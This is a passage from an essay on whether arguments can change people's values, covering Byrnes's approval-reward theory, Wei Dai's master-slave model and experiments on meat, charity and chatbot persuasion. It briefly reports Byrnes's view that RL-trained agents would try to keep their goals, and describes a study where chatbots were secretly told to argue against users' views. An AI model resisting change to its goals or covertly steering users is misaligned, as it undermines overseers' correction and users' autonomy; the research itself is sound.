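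On Byrnes's theory, Ruth turned against her desire for admiration partly because she wants to be admired. She respects the friend who criticised her ambition, and she likes to imagine that friend thinking well of her for being above it. The friend's argument may still have been a good one, since the theory is about what makes a conclusion attractive, not whether it is true.

People can come to be proud of something through the company they keep or through their own desires. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls these the "person-first" and "desire-first" routes. A child might be proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the cool older children know it. Or she might love the films, and over time that love might become part of how she sees herself. Callard's Bill could have come to classical music by either route. He might admire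 the friend who took him to concerts, or he might find one quartet beautiful and gradually start to think of himself as someone who loves music.

The theory also explains why people don't generally try to preserve their desires. An agent that wants cancer cured next year needs to keep wanting it until then. But if Ruth is proud of being a devoted teacher, her pleasure comes from how that looks now, whether or not she will still be devoted in ten years. If her friends admire people who grow and change their minds, she may also enjoy the thought of having changed.

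If Ruth's friends admired constancy, the same drive would make her want to stay as she is. Byrnes mentions other exceptions. Approval Reward also makes people want to impress real people in the future, which is a goal about future outcomes, like curing cancer. If Ruth badly wants to win next year's teaching prize, she has a reason to avoid a friend who might talk her out of it. Values can also become locked in to some extent, because whom someone admires and who she wants to be affect each other.

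One reader of Byrnes's post said they had deliberately changed whose approval they imagined, replacing a vague person with a fictional character type they chose. They soon felt proud of doing things for their own benefit, which had almost never happened before. Some of their other feelings weakened, including grief when relatives died. They described the result as a mess. This is only one person's account, but it is what we would expect if the drive stayed the same and its imagined audience changed.

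Byrnes developed this account to explain why people disagree about AI. As of December 2025, he expected agents trained by reinforcement learning to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately built it in, which he said nobody knew how to do. He thought such agents would try to keep their goals, and that reflection would only make them better at pursuing those goals. By contrast, people who reflect often side with their endorsed desires against their urges, and may change a great deal. He noted that language models, which learn by imitating people, behave to some extent as though they had the drive, but he took no position on whether this would last as they became more capable.

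### Where punishment came from

A reader pointed out that the theory doesn't explain how people began punishing those who break norms. The Approval Reward drive explains why people would follow a norm of honesty, since others approve of honest people. It can also explain why they punish liars, but only if onlookers already take this as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Before anyone had punished anyone, nobody could have learned this, so nobody would have expected approval for punishing a liar. Sympathy for victims might have started the punishment of harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

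Byrnes replied with a two-step account. First, people get angry for ordinary selfish reasons. Suppose one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Each sister makes the other's evening worse by arguing for her own choice, so they start to treat each other as enemies. Everyone who watches scenes like this learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike.

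In the second step, people use anger to show what they value. Suppose Carol admires Doris, and Doris loves baggy jeans. If Carol gets angry with someone for wearing tight ones, Doris will conclude that Carol strongly favours baggy jeans. Carol expects this and likes the thought, so mocking the tight jeans seems like a good idea to her.

The reader found this plausible, provided Byrnes could explain how someone comes to count as an enemy, which he said he hadn't worked out in detail. The reply answers the objection, but only by bringing in anger, so approval alone no longer explains why people enforce norms. It also shows how a group could come to care fiercely about something arbitrary, such as jeans, that nobody has an innate opinion about.

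### A concept of status, or only feelings

Byrnes's opponents in another dispute think evolution gave people something more abstract than a liking for approval. They point out that people pursue status over decades, through careers that didn't exist when human motives evolved. Depending on the group, status may come from money, technical skill or military success. People even want a good reputation on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. Sexual attraction seems to work differently. A man may be attracted to features that were once signs of fertility, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't change this. They conclude that evolution must have connected people's ability to plan with a general concept of status, which people learn to recognise wherever they grow up.

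Byrnes thinks feelings and learning are enough to explain status-seeking. He imagines Bob, who wants to sit with the cool kids at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a film star. An observer can call both of these status-seeking, but Bob may never have connected them. He only needs some innate system that makes each imagined future attractive when he thinks of it. Similarly, a caveman could make elaborate plans to get meat and others to get vegetables without having a concept of eating that covers both.

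Bob's case shows that people don't need a concept of status, but not that they lack one. Most adults can tell who has high status in a room, and some openly plan around it. They could have learned the concept by noticing what their ambitions had in common. Others doubt that "status-seeking" explains much, because it can fit opposite choices. If a man spends the evening with friends, one can say he is raising his standing among them, and if he works late, that he is after a promotion. A defender answered that the idea still rules out the many actions that would raise nobody's opinion of the person doing them.

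The answer affects how much an argument would have to cover. If Ruth has a single goal, to gain status, her friend's point that standing is relative applies to everything she does to pursue it. If she has only a collection of separate ambitions, she might agree that chasing status is silly and still want to direct the school play, because she has never thought of directing as chasing status. Her friend would have to address each ambition separately.

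### Dai's unconscious master

Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, a LessWrong post from around the start of 2010, describes an imaginary agent with two parts. The "master", which represents the unconscious, wants health, sex, status and power, and its goals never change. The "slave", which represents the conscious mind, controls what the agent says and does. It wants to gain pleasure and avoid pain, and has whatever other values the master gives it. The master can't act directly, but it can reward or punish the slave with pleasure and pain, and it can rewrite the slave's values without the slave knowing.

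In Dai's model, the master might make the agent obsessed with number theory so that it will win status as a mathematician. If circumstances change, the number theorist may suddenly become convinced that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy. He sincerely denies that status played any part, because he doesn't know about the master. The model similarly explains how someone can honestly want power to help people, then lose interest in helping them once he has it. Dai had Bertrand Russell in mind when writing about people who give up their old interests for political causes, and later expressed more sympathy for them.

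Argument has very little effect in Dai's model. The number theorist may have excellent reasons for going into politics, but he finds them convincing only when the change would serve the master. Byrnes's theory has no such hidden planner. The reward system he describes only reacts to thoughts as they occur, and he thinks a special instinct for self-deception is implausible as neuroscience. Byrnes would expect the number theorist to lose interest in mathematics if, for example, the people he admired began talking about politics.

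One reader of Dai's post objected that a master in control of pain would switch it off whenever it interfered with the master's goals, so torture wouldn't hurt. The same reader thought mathematics was a strange choice for a status-seeker, since it attracts far more talent than the available status could justify. Someone pointed out that Isaac Newton gained enormous status, and someone else replied that he had no children. The first reader suggested that people have a general tendency to become obsessed with whatever their society encourages, because human groups have needed very different skills in different places. This is close to Byrnes's view that the drive is general and the group determines what it attaches to.

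Others objected to the master itself. One said that the model explains a person by putting two smaller people inside him. Another accepted that pleasure and pain control people but denied that anything intelligent directs them, and described humans as "slaves with dead masters". On this view, evolution shaped what people find pleasant or painful long ago, and nobody adjusts this to suit modern life. This is a strong objection to the model as psychology, because the master would have to understand academic careers better than the mathematician does. But Dai had offered the model partly as a test case for attempts to work out someone's real preferences.

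Dai considered three answers to the question of whose preferences count. The first is to treat the agent as a whole. The master's goals are then its terminal values, and the love of mathematics is only a means to status, as the view that people's core values are fixed would also imply. The second is to count only the conscious part, perhaps because only conscious beings matter morally. But then the agent's real preference would depend on when one asks, since it would be for mathematics in March and for politics in April. Dai thought this element of chance seemed wrong.

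One reader tested the second answer with the example of a boy who loves video games and finds girls disgusting. If only his present conscious values counted, he would have to stay like that forever. Another reader was glad to have grown out of those views, but said the change was a disaster, "tantamount to death", for the boy he had been.

Dai's third answer is a compromise between the two parts. Dai attributed it to Hanson but admitted not understanding the reasons for it. A commenter on the post suggested that the conscious part might adopt values closer to the master's, so that the master wouldn't have to change them so often. The agent would have fewer sudden conversions but would lose the benefits of hypocrisy, since other people prefer to associate with someone who sincerely believes he isn't after status.

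### How feelings become principles

Byrnes and Dai explain how a person's interests can change, but people also turn their feelings into principles and follow them even when this leaves them worse off. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes how this might happen in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018). For example, anger at wrongdoers helps deter them, but people can feel that anger without understanding deterrence. They explain the feeling by supposing that crimes upset a balance in the world, which they call justice. Some then come to value justice for its own sake, and want criminals to suffer even when this would prevent no further crimes.

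Alexander tells a similar story about kindness. Helping others brings allies and raises a person's standing, so people evolved sympathy. Some people then developed sympathy into the idea that welfare is what matters, and later into utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should do whatever produces the most welfare. A utilitarian may give to strangers who will never repay her, or worry about the suffering of wild animals, though neither does much for her standing with her neighbours. If Alexander is right, a value can grow out of a concern with allies and status and end up conflicting with both. But he made up these histories to illustrate the idea and doesn't test them.

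He thinks people differ mainly in how far they move from working out consequences to treating the feeling as a principle, and that experience and education can shift them. Sometimes an argument changes only what a person is willing to defend. Alexander knows he couldn't catch HIV by touching infected blood on a chair, but he would still be reluctant to touch it. He would rather admit that he is being silly than invent a medical reason. Ruth might likewise admit that her pang at a colleague's success is foolish without expecting it to stop.

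Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, puts more weight on learning. In their example, a baby tastes juice, gets a reward, and becomes more likely to reach for juice it sees. Many such episodes build up a "shard", a learned tendency that steers the child towards juice in situations like those where it formed. Pope and Turner think adult values are collections of these shards. Reward shapes people's values, but people don't generally value reward itself, so someone who learned to love her friends because their company was rewarding now cares about the friends themselves.

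Byrnes agrees that desires come from learning, but dismisses shard theory in passing as one of several unsatisfying explanations of why people aren't ruthless. According to shard theory, if Ruth has a shard for her colleagues' respect, it should be strong in the staff room and weak on holiday, and when she plans ahead, it should steer her away from experiences that would weaken it. That would be a limited form of goal preservation. Byrnes, however, expects this kind of pressure only from desires about the future, not from Ruth's pride in who she is now.

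### Telling the three views apart

If people endorse whatever would impress those they admire, an argument against one of their values should work better once the people they admire have accepted it. Ruth's friend should find it easier to persuade her if the two teachers she looks up to also think rankings are silly. But this could happen on any of the three views, because the opinion of two excellent teachers is evidence about what matters in teaching. A better test would use someone whose talents have nothing to do with the question. If Ruth idolises a cellist, and the cellist's indifference to rankings moves her as much as the teachers' would, she probably isn't treating that indifference as evidence.

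Contempt should have the opposite effect. Byrnes describes a schoolgirl who despises a classmate so much that she starts to walk differently from her. An argument against rankings might therefore strengthen Ruth's attachment to them if she first heard it from a colleague she couldn't stand.

Experimenters would need to separate admiration from importance. Byrnes used to think that the more we admire someone, the more rewarding her approval is. He now thinks the reward depends on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her, as long as we don't see her as an enemy. If he is right, a boss Ruth mildly likes might influence her values more than a retired teacher she admires but has no dealings with.

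Someone who thinks argument changes only the means could say that Ruth agrees with people she admires to win their approval. In that case, she should lose interest in agreeing once she is sure they will never find out. If Byrnes is right, she should keep agreeing for some time, because she can still imagine their approval. If reasons can revise values directly, she should change her mind back when she finds a mistake in the argument, even if none of the people she admires has noticed it.

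If drives are fixed but their objects can move, arguments should also change what earns Ruth's respect, and what she hopes to be respected for, more easily than they change her wish for respect. A year after the conversation, she might no longer care about exam results but still feel a pang when a colleague's play gets more applause than hers. This would also fit the view that only means change, since plays are another way to win respect. To tell the two views apart, we would have to see what she did when the applause stopped. She would give up the plays if they were only a means, but might carry on for years if she had come to be proud of them. If a good argument ended her wish for anyone's respect, while her friends and her job stayed the same, this would be evidence that reasons can change the drives too.

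As a real example of a change in what people admire, Byrnes describes people who take highly paid jobs so they can give the money to charity. He says that most people who heard of this used to assume the donor was lying and really wanted the salary and prestige. The practice became more common, probably because a community formed that admired it. This fits his theory, but the community also spread the arguments for giving and would have attracted people who already wanted to give. To separate these explanations, one would need to know whether members who still accepted the arguments gave less after their friends left.

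Byrnes thinks that people who rebel against their society's norms are almost always following somebody else's, perhaps those of a historical figure or a character in a film. That may be true, but one could say it about any rebel afterwards, so the theory is too easy to defend if any imagined admirer counts. A fair test would be to ask people whom they admire before presenting the argument to them, and to use only those answers to predict who will change their values.

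## Does argument change what people judge and do?

Most experiments on moral argument are about meat or charity, not wishes like Ruth's to outrank her colleagues. They still bear on her case because they test argument against preferences that are plausibly inherited. An argument against eating meat competes with the taste for meat, and an argument for helping strangers abroad competes with people's stronger feelings for those near them. Researchers can also count hamburgers and dollars more easily than they can find out whether someone still feels hurt by a snub.

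Five things might have changed in Ruth: a belief, a plan, her behaviour, a desire she endorsed, and the drive itself. Most experimenters measured only one or two of these, and a change in one is weak evidence of a change in the others.

### Haidt's doubt about reasoning

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave the best-known reason to expect little from argument. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and reason afterwards to defend them. His most famous example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, tell nobody and are glad they did it. Most people immediately say this was wrong. When an interviewer asks why, they mention birth defects or emotional harm. When reminded that the story rules these out, many still say it was wrong but admit they can't explain why.

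Haidt thought argument changes people's minds mostly in conversation, when one person gets another to see a case differently and so to have a different intuition about it. He thought people rarely reason their way out of an intuition on their own. So if someone changes her opinion after hearing an argument, this doesn't refute him. Evidence that good arguments persuade people and bad ones don't would be more of a problem for his view.

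Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene looked for such evidence in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), using Haidt's own story. Some participants read a weak defence of the couple, roughly that their lovemaking added to the love in the world. Others read an evolutionary debunking argument, that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, and since this couple used contraception, the disgust was no sign that they had done wrong. Some participants had to answer at once and others had to wait two minutes. The debunking argument made people more accepting of the couple than the weak defence did, but only if they had to wait.

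The participants seem to have responded to the quality of the debunking argument once they had time to think, whether or not the argument is sound. They changed their belief about whether the couple had acted wrongly, but they may have felt as much disgust as before, because someone can decide that an act is blameless and still be disgusted by it.

### Students and meat

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professional ethicists with other professors on matters such as answering students' emails, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers, and found that the ethicists behaved no better. This suggests that moral argument may do little to change how people act, and it gave little reason to expect that one ethics class would affect what students had for lunch.

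In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article on its subject, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes in a small discussion class. In the article on meat, James Rachels argues that people's enjoyment of the taste doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms.

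A few days later, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students and looked particularly at purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals. In the meat group, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 per cent. So the class changed both beliefs and behaviour, and the evidence about behaviour didn't rely on students' own reports. The researchers also tried to measure food choices with vouchers, but few students redeemed them and the researchers could not detect an effect.

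The argument may not have been what changed the students' behaviour. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions on meat were vegetarians, and more than half the students in that group watched at least some of a video containing footage from factory farms. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore ran a second study with 730 students. All of them read Rachels's article and discussed it, but only half saw the video, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers asked separately about several of the things that might have changed:

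| What the researchers measured | Closest of the five | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Belief | 37% | 54% |
| Agreed that they would eat it at most once a week for a month | Plan | 27% | 34% |
| Agreed that they should feel guilty if they ate it | Endorsed desire | 32% | 42% |
| Food purchases that contained meat | Behaviour | 30% | 23% |

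The question about guilt is only a rough measure of whether students endorse a desire. A student who thinks he should feel guilty about eating a burger probably doesn't endorse his wish for one, but he might just be reporting a moral rule. The first three rows also lack a control group, because every student who answered the questions had taken the class. For purchases, the researchers compared the students with 226 others from outside the three courses, whose rate of buying meat hardly changed.

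Students who saw the video were no more likely than the others to call factory-farmed meat unethical. Slightly fewer of them pledged to avoid it for the next 24 hours (36 per cent, against 41 per cent of the others), though this difference could easily be chance. Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of purchases among students who saw the video, and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who didn't. The drop among those who didn't see it was only just statistically significant, and was too small to detect among purchases of at least $4.99. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students, far fewer than they had hoped for. Reading and discussion were enough to change students' opinions, but it is less certain that they were enough to change their purchases.

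Byrnes thinks people come to endorse whatever those they admire would approve of, which makes the teaching assistants' diets relevant. Of the students whose assistants described themselves as vegetarian, 31 per cent pledged, compared with 20 per cent of those whose assistants said they weren't. But students whose assistants openly ate meat still moved towards thinking that eating meat is wrong, and students' meat purchases fell by about the same amount whether or not their assistant was a vegetarian. Other students may have had more influence. The share of students who pledged ranged from 5 per cent in one discussion class to 79 per cent in another, and one assistant described a student who stood up and announced that she would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

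Students often failed to act on their new beliefs. After the class, students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical bought meat in 35 per cent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 per cent for the others. Even among those who said they would almost give it up for a month, the figure was 32 per cent. When the researchers searched the receipts, they couldn't confidently identify any student who had become vegetarian.

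Lessons on subjects other than ethics can also have an effect of this size. In 2020 the economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante published a trial with 215 students in ten economics classes. Half the classes were taught for about 55 minutes about how meat production affects the climate and how a vegetarian diet benefits health. The other half learned about economic inequality. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the first group's purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. Jalil's team later followed students for three years and reported a lasting reduction of 5.6 percentage points, so it is unclear how quickly the effect fades.

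Somebody who believes in a fixed core of values can easily explain Jalil's result by saying that the students already wanted to be healthy and learned that eating less meat would help. The effect of Rachels's argument is harder to explain this way, because the argument doesn't appeal to anything students want for themselves. But the students may already have disliked cruelty to animals, just as Sinhababu thinks Roberta disliked human suffering before she saw the film about textile workers. None of these researchers measured how much students cared about animals beforehand.

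Documentaries seem to do less than classes. In three randomised experiments published in 2021, Maya Mathur and colleagues showed people a film about the effects of meat on health, the environment and animals. Viewers said they intended to eat less meat, but they didn't report eating any less when the researchers took steps to stop them from just giving the answers they thought they should. Mathur later reviewed the more rigorous trials of ways to reduce meat-eating with Seth Ariel Green and Benny Smith, and they found that the average effect was small.

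We can't tell from this whether people who had been persuaded enjoyed meat any less. The closest evidence comes from *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), in which 101 people talked briefly with ChatGPT about eating meat. Afterwards, they were less committed to eating it and less inclined to believe it was necessary or natural, but just as inclined to believe it was nice. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. But participants trying to please the researchers could also have said they liked meat less, and they didn't. The conversation seems to have changed their beliefs but not their enjoyment.

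### Stories, arguments and strangers

Some of the best evidence for Haidt's side comes from research on charity. In a 2007 experiment, people gave more after seeing a photograph of Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, than after reading how many people needed help. People who saw the photograph with the statistics gave less than those who saw the photograph alone.

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May 2022) compared philosophical arguments for giving with a story about a child whose life donations had improved. In three of the four experiments, participants had a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 and could promise some of it to charity. The story reliably raised donations by about a dollar, with or without an accompanying argument. Only some of the arguments raised donations. The appeals seemed to work by absorbing readers and engaging their emotions and imaginations.

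Perhaps the arguments were not very good. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a prize for a better one and received 90 entries, many from professional philosophers. They tested 20 of these, then tested the best five again on new readers. People who read a passage from a school science textbook promised an average of $2.58 out of $10 to charity, while people who read one of the five finalists promised between $3.32 and $3.98. In the winning entry, Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer write that a donation of as little as $25 can keep someone in a poor country from going blind. They suggest that most readers would pay a thousand times as much, if they could, to save their own child's sight, and argue that the suffering of children in poor countries matters more than a thousandth as much as the suffering of one's own child.

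So dry argument can change behaviour, at least when the money is a small windfall that people will probably never receive. In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* (2024), Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie, Jason Nemirow and Cushman then tested all 90 entries with nearly 9,000 people. Arguments did better if they mentioned children, described the specific effects of a donation, or emphasised how much good a little money could do. Answering objections, pointing out that all people matter equally and appealing to the reader's self-interest helped less.

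This is mixed evidence that people respond to reasons. The fact that a small sum can do a lot of good is an excellent reason to donate. But philosophers would normally think an argument is better if it answers the main objections to it, and readers didn't seem to find such arguments more persuasive.

Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) tested more directly whether the quality of the reasons matters. In *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, they found that an argument in Singer's style raised more than no appeal, though a recipient's own story raised the most. They also gave some readers figures showing that a programme of cash payments to poor people worked very well, and gave others figures showing that it hardly worked. Both groups donated about the same amount, apparently because they took the presence of numbers as a reason to give without taking in what the numbers meant. In Paxton's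 experiment, people could tell a strong argument from a weak one only after a two-minute wait. Nobody made Vieira's readers stop to think, but perhaps they would have noticed the difference if they had.

### Telling people that evolution explains their neglect

In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues told people where their feelings came from, which makes this the charity experiment closest to the subject of evolved values. Their philosophical appeal begins with Singer's thought experiment about a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom almost everyone thinks we should save. According to the appeal, distant children matter just as much, but nearby ones affect us more because humans evolved in small groups in which people helped their neighbours and distrusted outsiders, who were often hostile. The appeal grants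 that this may incline us to ignore suffering far away, "but we don't have to act that way".

The researchers randomly assigned American adults to read this appeal, an emotional appeal with a picture of a girl called Aisha, both appeals in one order or the other, or nothing. Each participant had a chance of winning $100 and said how much of it should go to an effective charity if they won. The researchers analysed the answers of 975 people who passed their checks:

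| Appeal | Average pledge |
|---|---|
| None | $35.66 |
| Philosophical | $41.83 |
| Emotional | $45.51 |
| Emotional, then philosophical | $43.94 |
| Philosophical, then emotional | $47.40 |

People who read the philosophical appeal pledged about $6 more than people who read nothing. The appeal probably caused the increase, but this experiment alone is weak evidence for that. The main test gave a probability of 0.036, meaning that if the appeal did nothing, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur by chance less than 4 per cent of the time. The test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the appeal's favour. That is defensible because the researchers had predicted that the appeal would help, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the comparison ran from −6.45 to 0.28, with negative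 numbers favouring the appeal, so it includes zero. Another one-tailed test, better suited to pledges that clustered at $0, $50 and $100, gave 0.023.

After deciding how much to pledge, participants rated their feelings. Sympathy for poor children averaged 4.07 among people who read the philosophical appeal and 4.09 among those who read nothing. The groups did not differ significantly in how close they felt to such children or how morally responsible they felt for helping them. The appeals did leave people more upset.

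Taken at face value, these results show a small change in behaviour and no change in the drive, since people gave a little more to distant children without feeling any closer to them. Someone might behave this way if she accepted that her feelings were a poor guide to who needs help and decided to make up for them. But she would then presumably agree more strongly that she had a responsibility to help, and participants didn't. With only about 200 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a small change in feelings of closeness or responsibility.

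The experiment also doesn't show whether the passage about evolution made any difference. The appeal mentions drowning children, malnutrition and effective aid agencies too, and the control group read no text. Testing this would require removing the passage and seeing whether pledges fell. There is weak evidence from the contest entries that it may help. The five that mentioned human evolution raised an average of $3.93, compared with $3.39 for the others, and the most successful of the 90 was an adaptation of Lindauer's appeal. But all five also had other features associated with larger donations, such as mentioning children or particular hardships, and the most successful one told readers that $5 would buy a mosquito net.

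### Arguing with a chatbot

Haidt thought people change each other's minds mainly by talking, but it is hard to run an experiment in which hundreds of people have the same conversation. Language models make this much easier because a researcher can instruct one to argue for a given view and answer each person's objections.

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from utilitarian principles. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged each dilemma after discussing it. In half the dilemmas a harmful act would lead to a better result overall, and in the other half it wouldn't. The researchers compared each person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma to estimate separately how strongly the person objected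 to doing harm whatever the result, and how much the person cared about the result.

People moved towards the outlook of whichever chatbot they had talked to. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure, a large effect. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 for objecting to harm and 0.73 for caring about results. Lyu and colleagues think this shows that people had internalised the principles. That is possible, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

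In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, the researchers also asked about 11 new policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia, which the chatbots hadn't been told to discuss. They estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by making people more averse to doing harm, reduced their support for 10 of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. The experiments changed people's moral beliefs and perhaps their plans for voting, but the researchers did not check whether anyone behaved differently.

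Both chatbots were persuasive even though they argued for opposite principles, so we can't conclude that an argument is right just because it changes someone's values. Changing their minds doesn't make the participants unreasonable, because it makes sense to move towards one side of a hard question if you have heard a good case only for that side.

Other experiments found that people changed their moral judgements too. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person can save several people from a runaway trolley by switching it onto a track where it will kill someone else. In the other, the only way to save them is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. After reading a language model's counterargument, 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgement in the first case and 37 per cent did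 in the second. The researchers had expected fewer reversals in the footbridge case, which usually provokes a stronger gut reaction, but found no significant difference. This is evidence against the view that strong intuitions simply override reasoning.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. On average, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and the high ones fell from 7.5 to about 7. Both changes were still there two weeks later. People's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less.

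In this design, ratings could have changed without any argument, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. Participants also discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions, and their ratings of these didn't change, but those ratings began near the middle of the scale, where drift was less likely. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also found that participants thought the two chatbots were equally convincing. If participants had changed their minds because they recognised good arguments, they would probably have found the chatbot that argued more convincing than the one that made small talk.

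### Whether the change lasts, and whether people act on it

Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, followed people for 18 weeks after a short conversation in which a chatbot argued that it should be legal to buy and sell kidneys. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own views. People who had talked to the chatbot became more favourable to kidney markets than the control group, and they were still more favourable a week later. The difference was not statistically significant after seven weeks or after 18. Sheen still concludes that such conversations can have long-term effects, because after 18 weeks the people who had talked to the chatbot were slightly more favourable than they had been at the start. Comparing them with the control group is the fairer test, but only 350 of the original 632 participants were left by then, so a small lasting effect would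 have been hard to detect.

Sheen tried utilitarian arguments, arguments from duty, emotional appeals and stories, and none clearly worked better than the others. In a second study, people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their views more, but it made no difference whether they remembered the argument accurately. This is a little surprising if the argument kept their views changed, though people often keep a well-founded belief long after forgetting the evidence for it.

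Hearing the other side can also undo a change of mind. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, advice from robots and from humans shifted people's choices about equally. When participants heard different advice afterwards, they often moved back towards their original preference. Similarly, an argument at lunch might persuade Ruth that rank doesn't matter, and a conversation at the next staff party might change her mind back.

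Conversations with AI can affect behaviour as well as opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who also communicated by text. The AI was more than three times as effective at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. In related experiments on political opinions, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, even after the debaters had practised against it. It could write nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the debaters they had coached.

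The amount of information therefore seems to matter a lot, which is some evidence against the idea that moral and political opinions are only gut reactions. But many facts might persuade people either because they provide better reasons or because people can't answer them all. Researchers could test these explanations by having the AI give just as many facts, all true but most of them irrelevant.

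The people in all of these experiments had agreed to discuss a question, which they have fewer chances to do in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. They secretly instructed some voters' chatbots to argue against the voter's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these voters' views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation openly about basic income moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

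The main reason for the difference was that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it, the secretly persuasive chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40 per cent of the people who used it. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when it was probably strongest. Basic income is a policy and not a personal value, and people may guard their friendships and ambitions more closely. But an argument about status would also rarely come up. Ruth's friend raised the subject directly and Ruth heard her out, but most people probably go months without a conversation like that about anything they want.

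## Can the wish for status or friendship itself be weakened?

The students who bought less meat after studying ethics may have enjoyed it as much as ever, and Ruth might stop boasting but still want her colleagues' admiration. To find out whether a wish like hers can weaken, researchers have to measure the wish itself, and most have done so by asking people what matters to them.

The usual questionnaires follow the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People rate several dozen things, such as wealth, loyalty or an exciting life, for how important they are as guiding principles. Schwartz groups the answers into ten values, three of which come close to status and friendship. Power covers both prestige and control over people, so it mixes the two kinds of rank that Henrich and Gil-White separated. Achievement is personal success by the standards of one's society. Benevolence is concern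 for the welfare of people one is close to, which has more to do with being a good friend than with wanting friends.

Bardi and Goodwin, who proposed a model of how values change, define value change as a change in such a rating or ranking. They assume that people know their own values. People may know which values they endorse, but Ruth could honestly give "social recognition" a low rating and still feel a pang when the head praises someone else. A changed rating is therefore better evidence of a change in an endorsed desire than of a change in a drive.

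### How much adults' ratings move

Suppose all the teachers in Ruth's school come to care a little less about recognition as they get older. The average falls, but Ruth may still care more than almost any of her colleagues. The average could also stay the same while Ruth and a less ambitious colleague swapped ranks. Researchers use a correlation to measure how closely people keep their ranks. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and about 0 if earlier ranks don't predict later ones.

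Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years:

| Value | Correlation after 1 year | Correlation after 12 years | Average rating over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.45 | 0.38 | Fell, most among the youngest |
| Achievement | 0.47 | 0.41 | No clear change |
| Benevolence | 0.57 | 0.45 | Rose slightly among the youngest |

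Power had the lowest 12-year correlation of the nine values that Leijen and colleagues measured, but much of this apparent instability in the wish for status probably comes from the questionnaire. The correlation was already low after one year, though few people can have changed their basic ambitions that quickly, and it fell only a little further over the next eleven. They measured power with a single question, about social recognition, and people answer a single question rather erratically. They had five questions for benevolence, including one about true friendship.

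The average score for power did fall. Among people born between 1980 and 1992, it fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the 12 years, according to the fitted model. Leijen and colleagues scored each answer relative to the person's other answers, so some of these people may have wanted recognition as much as before but come to care more about other things, such as security. Older people changed less, and the oldest generation hardly changed.

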